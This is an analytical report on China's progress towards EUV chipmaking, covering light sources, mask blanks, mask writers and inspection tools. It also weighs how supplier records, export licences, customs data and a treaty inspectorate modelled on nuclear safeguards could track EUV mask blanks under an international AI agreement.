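In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV scanner. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*, which is based on the Reuters story, says that former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the machine and that the team finished it in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had made no working chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (Abdullahi, 2025) gives 2030 as more realistic. As of August 2026 the prototype had still not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

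Optics are a weak point. Abdullahi lists the mirrors among the biggest hurdles, and the team has relied on parts salvaged from older machines or bought through middlemen. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that China's leading DUV scanner uses Zeiss lenses. A country that still needs German lenses for DUV is unlikely to be close to making good EUV projection mirrors, which have to be more precise.

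Light sources are further along. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai company founded in 2024, showed a prototype EUV source at an industrial fair and said that 90% of the parts were Chinese. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026), the source produces more than 15 watts and can run for 100 hours. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* cautions that these are the company's own specifications, and that the machine on display may have been a different model. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production three to five years away. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different design, while ASML's sources deliver about 600.

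Huawei, which coordinates the Shenzhen project, doesn't claim to have EUV production. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said in October that China still relied on DUV while it developed EUV machines, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026). His statement is consistent with the other reports, but he probably wouldn't have disclosed a secret production line if one existed.

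Some of the Chinese work that could help with masks is much less mature than the word "breakthrough" suggests:

| Work | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Six-inch EUV mask | 2013 | Laboratory sample |
| Blank inspection with 38 nm light | 2024 | Simulation |
| Imaging mask defects with synchrotron light | 2025 | Review to guide a future system |
| Xizhi electron-beam machine | 2025 | Application testing |
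| Langdao's 15-watt source | 2026 | Prototype |

### Blanks

Two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one for microelectronics in Beijing and one for optics in Changchun, made China's first EUV mask on a standard six-inch plate. *32nm节点极紫外光刻掩模的集成研制* (杜, 李 and colleagues, 2013) describes how they did it. They polished a plate of Zerodur, a glass-ceramic that hardly expands, and sputtered 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers onto it to form the mirror. On top they put 20 nm of silicon dioxide to protect the mirror, and 70 nm of chromium as the absorber. They then wrote the pattern with an electron-beam machine and etched it into the chromium.

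They measured a flatness error of 110 nm on the plate, roughly twice the average for Hoya's commercial plates at the time. A height error that large moves the image on the wafer by 2.9 nm, according to the formula given earlier.

The polished plate also had a roughness of 0.9 nm. Roughness scatters light out of the reflected beam, and the share that remains is approximately:

share remaining = exp(−(4π × roughness ÷ λ)²)

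If the mirror copied the plate's roughness exactly, a roughness of 0.9 nm would leave only about half the light, compared with 98% at 0.15 nm. But the finished chromium surface had a roughness of only 0.1 nm, so either the coatings smoothed the plate or the two measurements covered different scales.

杜 and colleagues describe the mask as having few defects, but they report neither a defect count nor the mirror's reflectivity, which would be the two most useful numbers for judging the blank. Their pattern had features less than 100 nm wide, with errors below 20 nm. On the wafer that would be 25 nm features with errors of up to 5 nm, or 20% of their width, which is too much for an advanced chip. The mask would still have been good enough to test whether a scanner could form an image.

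All this is thirteen years old, and Chinese laboratories can presumably do better now. The Changchun institute has kept working on EUV mirrors. TMTPost's *厚度决定速度* (2026), a Chinese article about Langdao, lists mirrors and multilayer coatings from the institute's network among the domestic parts available to the company. These mirrors collect light from the hot tin and send it towards the rest of the machine.

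Someone who makes collector mirrors already has the vacuum equipment and knows how to control the thickness of each layer and measure how well the stack reflects. But a collector, like a scanner's other mirrors, can tolerate specks that would ruin a blank. To make blanks, they would still have to learn to polish flat plates and keep them almost free of particles, which is what delayed S&S Tech.

China's chip-equipment industry could help it make EUV blanks. Chinese firms supplied more than 40% of the etching and thin-film deposition equipment that the country's chip factories bought in 2025. Most of those machines are built to process wafers and would not make a clean EUV blank without changes, but their designers already know how to keep particle counts low in a vacuum chamber. Chinese firms would probably still have to develop an equivalent of Veeco's ion-beam machine or obtain one indirectly.

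*光掩模* (Pan, 2025), a Chinese broker's report on masks of all kinds, found that China's mask makers still got most of their equipment and materials from abroad. A state programme there would therefore have few experienced domestic suppliers, even for ordinary blanks.

My estimate would be too precise if it named a year, but low-grade blanks with a working mirror are probably within China's reach now.

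### Mask writers and the Xizhi machine

杜 and colleagues wrote their mask on a JEOL JBX-6300FS, a Japanese research machine. Its beam was 4 nm wide, much finer than the pattern they needed. China can therefore make EUV test masks without building its own writer, and the single-beam writers it has bought for DUV masks could make better test masks.

In 2025 the Hangzhou city government announced what it called China's first commercial electron-beam lithography machine, named Xizhi. *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, by the American think tank CSIS, reports a claimed precision of 0.6 nm and lines 8 nm wide. Xizhi draws circuits directly on a wafer with a beam of electrons, so it needs no mask. It suits laboratories that make a few devices and often change the design.

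An electron-beam writer is much too slow to replace an EUV scanner. Suppose the beam carries 10 nanoamps, the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, and half of a 300 mm wafer needs exposure. The beam would need to deliver about 35,000 microcoulombs, which would take about 41 days for one layer of one wafer. A scanner that exposed only five wafers an hour would print almost 5,000 in that time.

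A mask is a more realistic job, since the machine has to write it only once. Half of a full-size EUV pattern is 65 square centimetres:

65 × 100 = 6,500 microcoulombs

6,500 ÷ 0.01 microcoulombs per second = 650,000 seconds ≈ 7.5 days

One such machine, working 80% of the time, could write about 39 masks a year. The line making one AI chip design in the earlier example needs 86 attempts at writing a mask each year, so it would need three machines. With one copy of each mask and no corrections, it would need only 29 attempts, so one machine would be enough. The estimate of 39 masks a year depends on an assumed beam current, and a beam of 1 nanoamp would take 75 days per mask.

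The main difficulty is placing shapes accurately, not drawing them small enough. If Xizhi really can draw 8 nm lines, it can draw the smallest shapes on a 5 nm mask, which are about 24 nm wide. But it would also have to put every shape in the right place across more than 100 mm, and stay accurate for a week. The claimed precision of 0.6 nm might refer only to the small area that the beam can reach without moving the stage. If so, it is weak evidence of accuracy across a whole mask.

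A better use of the Xizhi technology would be to build a faster mask writer. Xizhi's electron source, lenses, stage and software that corrects for scattered electrons would all be useful. Engineers would have to add beam-shaping openings and fast electronics to build a variable-shaped-beam writer, or the beam-switching chip and a much faster data system to build a multi-beam writer. Xizhi is therefore stronger evidence that China could copy the older variable-shaped-beam writers than that it could copy IMS's multi-beam writers.

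CSIS is sceptical of the announcement as a whole, because Chinese cities and universities compete for funding and have reasons to exaggerate. But it also calls the machine a genuine step forward for domestic research and lists mask production among the normal uses of electron-beam tools. Both judgments are reasonable, because a machine that disappoints commercially can still write a few dozen masks for a government willing to wait.

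### Inspection

The scientists who run Shanghai's synchrotron are studying how to image EUV mask defects. *基于同步辐射极紫外光源的掩模缺陷表征技术* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews instruments at synchrotrons around the world, partly to guide the design of a Chinese system for six-inch EUV masks. Synchrotron light is stable, tunable and clean, so researchers can study defects without first solving the problem of tin debris.

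Zhang and colleagues concentrate on two methods. In the first, a zone plate (a small disc of very fine rings) diffracts the light to form a magnified image of the mask. In the second, called ptychography, a beam scans the mask in overlapping steps while a camera records the scattered light. Software then calculates the image, including the phase of the light, so the method can show phase defects directly.

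These methods suit China because neither needs the large, extremely precise mirrors that its scanner programme lacks. Both are better for examining known defects than for searching a whole mask quickly. A state could use a synchrotron to identify the kinds of defect in its blanks, change the polishing or coating, and check the result, but it would need a faster tool to inspect every blank it used.

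Another option is a compact source that fires a laser into gas to produce EUV light, like the one in Samsung's in-house review system. *Generation of Ultrafast Extreme Ultraviolet Light Source* (Zeng, 2024), from the Zhangjiang Laboratory in Shanghai, discusses using such sources to inspect chips and masks. *Mask Blank Inspection with Multi-wavelength High Harmonic Source* (2024) simulates a blank inspection tool that uses this kind of light. In the simulations, 38 nm light detected surface defects less than 10 nm across better than 13.5 nm light did, once the calculation included the source's brightness at each wavelength.

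The 38 nm light could also penetrate the mirror and detect some phase defects, particularly those 7 to 20 nm high and 20 to 80 nm wide. But a bump only 1.3 nm high can print, so a tool that works best on bumps at least five times as high could pass a bad blank. Simulations also leave out vibration, dirt and other practical problems. The design is plausible for a first screening tool, but it is weak evidence that China could match Lasertec.

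Inspection engineers can get a light source, mirror coatings and people who know how to align EUV optics from a scanner programme. They still need to get low-noise cameras, an accurate stage and software that distinguishes a defect from a harmless variation from elsewhere. Chinese suppliers had about 25% of China's market for chip measurement equipment in 2025, so they have some experience with these parts, mostly from ordinary factory tools.

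### A source with two uses

Langdao's source shows how hard it can be to tell inspection work from scanner work. An inspection tool needs at most about a tenth of a watt, so 15 watts is ample if the light is bright enough. Langdao claims a brightness of 100 watts per square millimetre per steradian, a measure of how much light comes from a small area into a given range of angles. Mirrors cannot increase brightness, so the most power the source could put on a patch of the mask is:

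power = brightness × area of the patch × solid angle

For a patch 0.1 mm wide, lit over the same range of angles as in a standard EUV scanner, the solid angle is about 0.021 steradians. The maximum power is then 100 × 0.01 × 0.021, or about 21 milliwatts before losses in the mirrors. This is within the range of 1 to 100 milliwatts that Juschkin and colleagues calculated for searching whole masks, so Langdao's source could in principle serve an inspection tool.

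Foreign firms already sell sources of this size for inspection. Photonics Media lists a 20-watt source from the American company Energetiq for actinic mask inspection. Japan's Gigaphoton also makes EUV sources mainly for inspection and measurement, according to TMTPost. The way the light is produced doesn't distinguish inspection sources from scanner sources either. EEJournal (2014) reported that Adlyte was developing inspection sources while Cymer, now part of ASML, dominated scanner sources. Both companies fired lasers at droplets of tin.

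But 15 watts might also be enough for a very slow scanner. A commercial scanner with a 250-watt source took about 26 seconds per wafer. With 15 watts and mirrors of the same quality, a scanner would take about seven minutes per wafer, or process about eight wafers an hour. The real rate would probably be lower, because Langdao probably measured its 15 watts close to the tin, before the collector had lost much of the light. Its 1,000-watt laser, at an efficiency of just over 2%, produces only about 20 watts of EUV in total. Even so, half that rate would be four wafers an hour, close to the five assumed earlier for a home-built scanner.

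Langdao calls its current model a low-power source on its product page, but its staff told visitors that this model could do test exposures for chips. The company is also developing a high-power version.

The design of a source offers some clues to whether it is meant for inspection or lithography. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®*, argues that sources that make plasma with an electric discharge are cost-effective for inspection but a poor choice for lithography. Harbin's 100-watt source is of this general type. But the argument is about the cost of running a commercial factory, which a state might accept. A very powerful source would be clearer evidence of a scanner, because an inspection tool couldn't use the extra light without heating the mask.

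### How soon could China have EUV?

Published forecasts differ partly because they are about different achievements.

Low and colleagues use ASML's history to make two estimates of when Chinese EUV machines will print chips at the 5 nm node or below in large-scale commercial production. For the first, they judge that the Shenzhen prototype resembles the demonstration tools ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC used EUV for 5 nm production in 2020. Adding that gap to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. For the second, they count from the start of commercial EUV development in 1997, 23 years before 5 nm production. If China's effort began between 2015 and 2021, the same gap gives 2038 to 2044.

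Low and colleagues cite a shorter forecast from Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who expects China to have pre-commercial EUV tools by 2030. Experts whom Jo interviewed in October 2026 doubt that China can develop a viable scanner within a decade.

| Forecast or target | Achievement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| Reuters' sources | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
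| Dylan Patel | Pre-commercial tools | By 2030 |
| Experts in Jo | Viable scanner | After about 2036 |
| Low and colleagues, from machines | Large-scale commercial production | 2037–2039 |
| Low and colleagues, from the industry | Large-scale commercial production | 2038–2044 |

The late 2030s are a reasonable first estimate for commercial production, but the estimate rests on the experience of one company, ASML. China could go faster because it already knows which approaches worked. ASML, for example, spent years on xenon before it settled on tin. China also employs some of ASML's former engineers and can take apart foreign equipment. Low and colleagues expect AI to help with software, simulation and experiments too, though they don't estimate how many years it might save. China could be slowed by its suppliers, which are less experienced than Zeiss or TRUMPF were, and by its chipmakers,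 which have been reluctant to test domestic scanners.

Tom's Hardware describes a July 2026 report that China had started making immersion DUV scanners in small numbers, with about five planned for that year and 20 for 2027. The next day, Reuters identified the maker as a state-owned company. This is real progress from a prototype, but the first machines are going to chipmakers for validation, they still need many Japanese parts, and nobody has published their speed or accuracy. Jinho Ahn, the Hanyang University professor, told Jo that an earlier Chinese DUV machine had also attracted attention, but he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

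A hidden line need not be commercial, so forecasts of working chips matter more than forecasts of large-scale production. Some chips by the early 2030s therefore seem plausible, even if large-scale production takes until the late 2030s or longer.

### Would the masks or the scanner come first?

Engineers need simple masks first, to test whether a scanner can form an image. Toppan began selling EUV masks when the first scanner able to print a full-size exposure appeared, which the company dates to 2005. China had its first six-inch EUV mask twelve years before the Shenzhen prototype was finished.

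Masks good enough for production take longer to develop. DNP developed its process for 5 nm EUV masks in 2020, the year TSMC began 5 nm production. Mask makers and chipmakers improved their processes together, because printed wafers show which mask defects matter.

S&S Tech's experience is a rough guide to how long it takes to develop blanks. The company made its first EUV blank after about three years and was still seeking Samsung's approval after nine. If China began serious work in 2021, the later of the two start dates that Low and colleagues use, then at the same pace it would have made its first blank in 2024 and would have blanks close to commercial quality by 2030. China might be slower, because S&S Tech had a leading chipmaker to test its blanks and easier access to foreign tools. But China could have started before 2021, since the Changchun institute was already involved in making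 a mask in 2013.

On that timetable, blanks would be ready for small-scale use before a scanner could make many chips, and would be unlikely to delay the first chips. The programme could begin with small test chips and throw away many masks. Blanks could become the main constraint later, if the scanner worked well enough to print large AI chips but defects still spoiled most masks.

A state also doesn't have to make everything at once. The Shenzhen team combined its own work with second-hand foreign parts, and a mask programme could do the same, putting its own mirrors on imported glass and using a JEOL writer already in the country. Each item it learned to make would mean one less foreign sale that someone might notice. Glass, resist and spare parts for the writer might be among the last things it had to buy.

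## What could suppliers, export licensing and treaty inspectors see?

The companies that sell EUV blanks and mask tools know where nearly all of them went. Governments see much less, mostly the shipments that cross a border and need a licence. No international body receives records from either. Treaty inspectors could collect these records fairly easily because there are so few sellers, but the resulting accounts would cover only declared plants.

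### Who holds the records now

| Record | Who keeps it | Does an authority receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Order and specification | Supplier and buyer | Not routinely |
| Export licence application | Exporter | Yes, the exporting country's licensing office |
| Customs declaration | Exporter, importer and shipping agent | Yes, customs on both sides |
| Defect map sent with a blank | Blank maker and mask shop | No |
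| Installation and acceptance tests | Toolmaker and owner | Not unless a licence requires it |
| Service visits and spare parts | Toolmaker and owner | Only for parts that need an export licence |
| Remote connection to a tool | Toolmaker, if the owner allows one | No |

SEMI's *Specification for Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Substrates and Blanks* (2013), the industry standard, describes the properties that a buyer and a supplier should agree in the purchase order. The blank makers Hoya and AGC therefore know how many blanks each customer bought and what quality it required. If a company with no test equipment to calibrate ordered fifty low-grade blanks, the seller might be the only one to notice.

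A blank maker learns little more after delivery, because a blank needs no installation, repairs or software. A toolmaker can keep track of its machines for years, because its engineers return to maintain them. Engineers who had assembled and tested a mask writer at the customer's site would notice on a later visit if it had moved, and they could check its logs to see how many plates it had written.

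An owner can end that contact by refusing visits and unplugging the remote connection. The toolmaker then can't tell whether the owner scrapped the machine, sold it or found someone else to repair it. Sanctions that forbid engineers to service tools at a suspect site make the tools harder to run, but the government that imposes them also loses the engineers' reports.

Authorities learn least from sales within one country. Hoya needs no export licence to sell blanks to DNP, because both companies are in Japan. EU rules also generally require no licence for shipments between member states, so IMS could send a mask writer from Austria to the mask plant in Dresden without one. A list of mask tools compiled from export licences would miss such machines, even though nobody had tried to hide them.

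### Which items need an export licence

EUV blanks have been on export control lists for years. Entry 3B001.j of the American list, as copied in the distributor Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, covers blanks that have a mirror of molybdenum and silicon, are specially designed for EUV lithography, and comply with P37, SEMI's standard for EUV blanks. The EU list has an entry with the same number because both lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than forty countries on which goods to control.

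The reference to P37 is a weak point. The standard mainly ensures that blanks fit the industry's carriers, tools and scanners, and SEMI now marks it as inactive. A 12-inch blank, or one in a special format for a home-built scanner, might not comply and so might not be controlled. An exporter could argue the same for plates that failed inspection. Restrictions on particular buyers and end uses might still stop the sale, but it would be safer to define the blank by its mirror, which an inspector can measure.

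Finished masks used to be easier to export than blanks because the older control-list entry covers masks only for chips that are on one part of the list, such as radiation-hardened chips. Most ordinary commercial processors are not on that part. The United States added EUV masks in general in September 2024, and the EU did so a year later. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists new entries for EUV masks and EUV pellicles, and University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* gives 15 November 2025 as the date they took effect.

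Export rules on mask writers are older and broader. The Wassenaar list covers mask-making tools that use a focused electron, ion or laser beam and can place a pattern to within 17 nm. Writers for 5 nm EUV masks are far more accurate than that, but so are many single-beam machines built for DUV masks. An application to export a writer therefore shows that someone wants to make good masks, which could be for either DUV or EUV.

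The EU's latest export controls cover equipment for developing and inspecting EUV masks. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported the planned change in September, and according to AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide for exporters, it took effect on 20 November 2026. Until then, exporters had to check the lists of individual countries. Spain's list covers chip inspection equipment and the Dutch list covers tools for measuring chips, according to *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026).

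The EU change matters for Zeiss's review tools. Japan's rules matter more for machines that search whole masks, because Lasertec, which makes them, is Japanese. Since July 2023, Japan has required export licences for tools that inspect EUV blanks and masks.

AEB also lists machines that deposit molybdenum and ruthenium among the new EU entries. EUV blanks contain both metals, but chipmakers also use them for the wiring inside chips, so a licence for one of these machines would be weak evidence of blank production. The entry may not even cover the machines that coat blanks.

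Licensing works best against an isolated buyer. A shipment of EUV blanks to a Chinese company would need individual scrutiny. Shipments to allied countries often travel under a general or bulk licence that covers many deliveries, so the authorities learn less about each one. A chipmaker in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States that hid a scanner among its declared ones would buy its blanks through these less closely watched channels.

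### What a refused licence reveals

Suppose a Japanese supplier applies to send 30 EUV blanks to an optics company that has no known EUV equipment, and the government refuses. An intelligence agency would want to know why the company needed 30 blanks. The sale never appears in customs data, but the licensing office has the buyer's name and address, the quantity, the specification and the stated use from the application.

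One refusal is weak evidence, because the company might have wanted the plates for research, or a middleman might have been looking for customers. Several refusals can form a pattern. For example, if related companies tried to buy low-expansion glass, an ion-beam deposition machine and a tool for inspecting blanks, they were probably trying to make EUV blanks, even though the first two items have other uses.

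EU countries already notify one another of export licence refusals, so that a buyer refused in one country can't simply try another. A treaty body could share refusals from Japan, the EU, the United States and South Korea in the same way. It should also ask suppliers about serious enquiries they turned away, because those never become licence applications.

Refused export licences become weaker evidence as controls get stricter, because a buyer who expects a refusal will go to a middleman or a domestic firm instead of letting a supplier apply. A year without refused licences for EUV blanks could mean that nobody wanted them or that those who did had stopped asking. Refusals are probably most useful early in a programme, before its managers have learned what they can't buy.

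### Why customs data mix EUV with DUV

Customs offices classify goods to set tariffs, and a scanner's wavelength doesn't affect its tariff. The international code puts machines that make or repair masks in the same subheading, 8486.40, as machines that assemble finished chips. Optical tools that inspect masks share subheading 9031.41 with tools that inspect wafers. A Lasertec actinic tool and an ordinary DUV wafer inspection machine could therefore appear on the same line of a country's trade statistics.

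EUV mask blanks are no easier to separate from other blanks in trade statistics. TariffLens, a website that collects customs decisions, reproduces part of an American ruling on the quartz plates used for mask blanks. The description of the goods depended on the plates' material and on how the manufacturer had polished and heated them. EUV plates are made of a different glass, which could help a customs officer, but the statistics don't record the type of glass.

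Chinese demand is helping to raise Hoya's DUV blank sales, which shows how large this problem is. If a country imported 20,000 blanks a year, all for DUV, 10% growth would add 2,000 plates, compared with 171 for the hidden line in the earlier worked case.

The hidden line's purchases would be easier to see in prices than in quantities. If DUV blanks cost $1,000 each and EUV blanks $20,000, the line's 171 EUV blanks would add $3.4 million to a $20 million bill and raise the average price per blank from $1,000 to about $1,160. But a switch to more expensive DUV blanks would raise the average too, and Hoya reports that a better mix of products has already helped its DUV sales. A dishonest importer could also declare a false price.

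Countries can add their own digits to the international customs code, so Japan, Singapore and South Korea could give EUV blanks a separate number. That would cost little and make honestly declared trade visible in customs data. It wouldn't catch EUV blanks labeled as DUV, since the plates are the same size and a customs officer is unlikely to X-ray the mirror coating.

### What proposals for AI agreements cover

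Proposals for verifying AI agreements focus mostly on chips and data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six track chip production, but only three include inspections of chip factories and only two include export controls on chipmaking equipment. Masks don't appear in any of the comparison's categories.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed treaty text. Under Article VI, a technical body would monitor chip factories and "key inputs to chip production", partly to prevent anyone from building a supply chain outside the agreement. A member could sell chipmaking equipment to another member only if the treaty's executive council agreed unanimously. Sales to non-members would be refused by default.

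Neither the article nor its commentary mentions masks, though the commentary names EUV scanners as a key input. A mask writer would probably count as chipmaking equipment anyway, but a blank is a material, so the rules on equipment sales might not apply to it, and the treaty would have to list it as a key input. The draft leaves its technical definitions to annexes, which would be the natural place to add EUV blanks, masks and inspection tools.

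Baker comes closer to covering them. He describes monitoring suppliers of manufacturing materials as well as machines, and he suggests cameras at suppliers where production is very concentrated. He doesn't mention masks, but two companies make nearly all EUV blanks, so their production is about as concentrated as that of any material in chipmaking.

Other proposals could cover masks with little change. Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors visit chip factories and examine samples of chips, sometimes partway through production. The same inspectors could count the masks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to help verify many kinds of claim, including those about chip production. Mask engineers would be worth interviewing because they know which designs a shop has written and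 how many copies it made.

### A system of accounts for blanks

An inspectorate could follow each EUV blank from the supplier until someone destroys it:

1. Blank makers report every EUV blank they ship, including test plates and rejects. Toolmakers report deliveries, moves and service visits for mask writers and actinic tools.
2. Each blank carries a unique code, which stays on it after it becomes a mask.
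3. The mask shop reports each delivery at once and leaves the box unopened for a day or two, so that inspectors have a chance to arrive and check it.
4. The shop records what happens to each blank. It can become a mask, a test plate or scrap, go back to the supplier or stay in stock.
5. The wafer factory records each mask it receives and retires.
6. Inspectors compare the suppliers' figures with the shop's and the factory's, and check some of the plates themselves.

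The third step copies a rule of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Baker explains that some plants must declare certain materials on arrival and hold them for a set time, while inspectors make random visits at short notice. The operator can't safely make a false declaration, because an inspector might arrive while the material is still there.

The industry already has much of what the second step needs. SEMI has a standard for machine-readable square barcodes, though someone could copy a barcode onto a different plate. They could not copy the plate's defects, and SEMI's *Specification of Fiducial Marks for EUV Mask Blank* covers the reference marks from which blank makers measure the positions of those defects.

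If two blanks each have ten defects, measured to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the chance that any defect on one lies at the same position as any defect on the other is about one in 40 million. Two or three matching positions would therefore be enough to identify a plate. The check would not work on a blank without defects, and it would work best on blanks with larger ones, because the absorber covers the mirror and only some of the bumps show through.

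Inspectors need to track scrapped plates as carefully as working masks. Scher and colleagues propose counting a broken AI chip as working until inspectors have overseen its destruction. The same rule for blanks would stop a mask shop from reporting a good plate as scrap and passing it to someone else. The shop would have to store its scrapped plates between inspections, but 500 of them weigh only about 160 kg.

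### A worked reconciliation

Suppose a mask shop reports these figures for a year:

| Entry | Blanks |
|---|---|
| In stock on 1 January | 400 |
| Received, according to suppliers | 2,000 |
| **To account for** | **2,400** |
| Became masks and went to declared factories | 1,700 |
| Scrapped | 190 |
| Used as test plates | 90 |
| Returned to suppliers | 20 |
| In stock on 31 December | 380 |
| **Accounted for** | **2,380** |

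The accounts are 20 blanks short. That is less than 1% of the total, but enough to make one mask for every layer of a chip with 20 EUV layers, if none failed. The reason could be innocent, such as a box still in transit on 31 December or a broken plate that nobody recorded. Every blank has a code, so inspectors could ask about each of the 20 by number. Nuclear inspectors often have to weigh or sample powders and liquids, so small differences can come from measurement error, but a count of whole plates should be exact.

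A careful cheat would make the books balance, most simply by recording the missing blanks as scrap and putting dummy plates in the boxes. Random checks can catch this. If *M* of the *N* scrapped plates are fake, the number of boxes an inspector must open to have a probability *p* of finding at least one fake is roughly:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M ÷ N)

If 40 of the 190 scrapped plates were fake, an inspector who opened 10 boxes would have a 90% chance of finding at least one fake. A company like Samsung might scrap about 500 EUV blanks a year, and a hidden line making one AI chip design could take 96 of those. The inspector would then need to open 11 boxes for the same 90% chance. For the most sensitive nuclear material, the IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95%.

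Smaller thefts are harder to find. If only five of the 190 plates were fake, the inspector would have to open 87 boxes, so it would be simpler to check them all.

Finished masks are harder to check because a large chipmaker keeps so many. If a company held 20,000 EUV masks and had sent 20 of them to a hidden scanner, inspectors would need to check about 2,300 for a 90% chance of finding one missing. Automated mask stores could instead read the code on every mask, but the company runs the stores and could falsify the results, so inspectors would need their own readers.

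A chipmaker could use spare masks from its declared scanners in a hidden scanner that printed the same chip, and its records would still account for every plate. Inspectors might notice that a mask was missing from its declared factory, but only if they visited while it was gone.

### Trade secrets and countries outside the agreement

Chipmakers would object to these accounts, and they would have good reason. The figures in the table show that the shop's mask yield is about 90%, which a rival would like to know. The number of masks sent to each factory could reveal when a new chip was coming, and the pattern on a mask is part of the chip's design.

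Inspectors can check a plate without seeing its pattern. They can read the code through a window in the container, and X-rays from a corner of the plate would confirm that it had an EUV mirror. The shop could file its daily records in encrypted form and hand over the keys only for the days that inspectors picked. It couldn't change the records after filing them, and inspectors would never see most of them. Inspectors would still learn something about yields, so the inspectorate would have to keep its data from governments that might pass it to their own chipmakers.

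Governments have accepted greater intrusions. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy plants are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. The two countries also let each other station 30 monitors outside missile factories to check what left. This method would work poorly at mask shops, because a mask fits in a backpack and the monitors only had to examine objects large enough to hold a missile.

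Countries that stay out of the agreement are a bigger problem, though how big depends on which ones. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China are the first members of the executive council. If only those two joined, there would be no reports from Hoya, AGC, NuFlare or Lasertec. Japan would have to join, as would the EU, to cover IMS and Zeiss, and Singapore, where Hoya makes blanks. South Korea would also matter if Samsung approved S&S Tech's blanks.

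Taiwan has the most EUV scanners but can't easily sign treaties. Scher and colleagues note that it isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI, which could include Taiwan's mask shops.

A buyer in a non-member country would still appear in the accounts because the supplier would report the sale, but inspectors couldn't follow the blanks after delivery. Members could refuse such sales, or allow them only if the buyer let inspectors return to check the blanks. Neither rule would help with a non-member that made its own blanks.

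### What nuclear inspectors learned

Accounting for mask blanks would resemble the IAEA's ordinary safeguards, applied under agreements that began in the early 1970s. A state declares its nuclear plants and the material in them, and inspectors check that nothing has gone missing. Baker found no case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under these safeguards. Perhaps the inspections deterred governments, but it was also often easier to build an undeclared plant somewhere else.

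Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities under ordinary safeguards without the International Atomic Energy Agency noticing. The agency also missed research in Yugoslavia and foreign purchases by South Korea. Its inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. Accounts of mask blanks would have the same weakness. Inspectors could use them to find that a declared mask shop was missing 20 blanks, but they would have no accounts to check if a state polished and coated its own glass in an undeclared building.

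After Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, governments negotiated a stronger agreement called the Additional Protocol, which came into use later that decade. States that accept it must also declare related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges. Inspectors can ask to visit almost any location, usually with a day's notice, and can take samples to look for traces of nuclear material.

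An equivalent for EUV masks would require states to declare plants that polish six-inch plates of low-expansion glass, machines that can coat the plates with molybdenum and silicon, electron-beam writers and sources of 13.5 nm light, even though most of these have other uses. Inspectors could then visit an optics institute that had all four and ask what it was making. Sampling would help them less than it helps the IAEA, because uranium particles are distinctive and stay in a building for years, while dust containing molybdenum or silicon could come from many factories.

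Even with wider access, inspectors need leads on where to look. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, the IAEA learned of the sites mainly from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where inspectors had exceptional powers after its defeat in the Gulf War. For EUV, refused export licences, unusual orders and tips from service engineers could provide some of these leads.

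The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is another useful model. It required Iran to report a wide range of nuclear-related purchases to an oversight body. A similar rule for EUV would require a state to report purchases of items such as low-expansion glass and ion-beam machines. The state could still legally buy the glass for a telescope, but buying it without reporting it would itself be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what it was for.

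The workload would be modest compared with nuclear inspections. Monthly visits to 20 blank plants and mask shops would come to 240 inspections a year, while the IAEA carried out about 2,900 a year in 2019 and 2020. The IAEA also checked some 25,000 seals a year, about as many as the number of EUV blanks the world is estimated to use annually.

Even the stronger system takes a long time to rule out secret facilities. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement had undeclared nuclear material or activities. Many other states have never accepted the Additional Protocol.

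## Are masks harder to hide than the scanner, and is the evidence independent?

Masks are far easier to hide than a scanner, because a year's supply for one AI chip weighs about 30 kg. The purchases can be harder to hide if the owner has to keep buying from a few foreign firms. How much mask evidence adds to scanner monitoring depends on whether owners who manage to hide a scanner can usually hide its masks too.

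### The 2026 dispute over a scanner in China

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told ASML's senior executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed one of the company's EUV scanners could be operating in China. ASML denied this, telling Reuters that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any part specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

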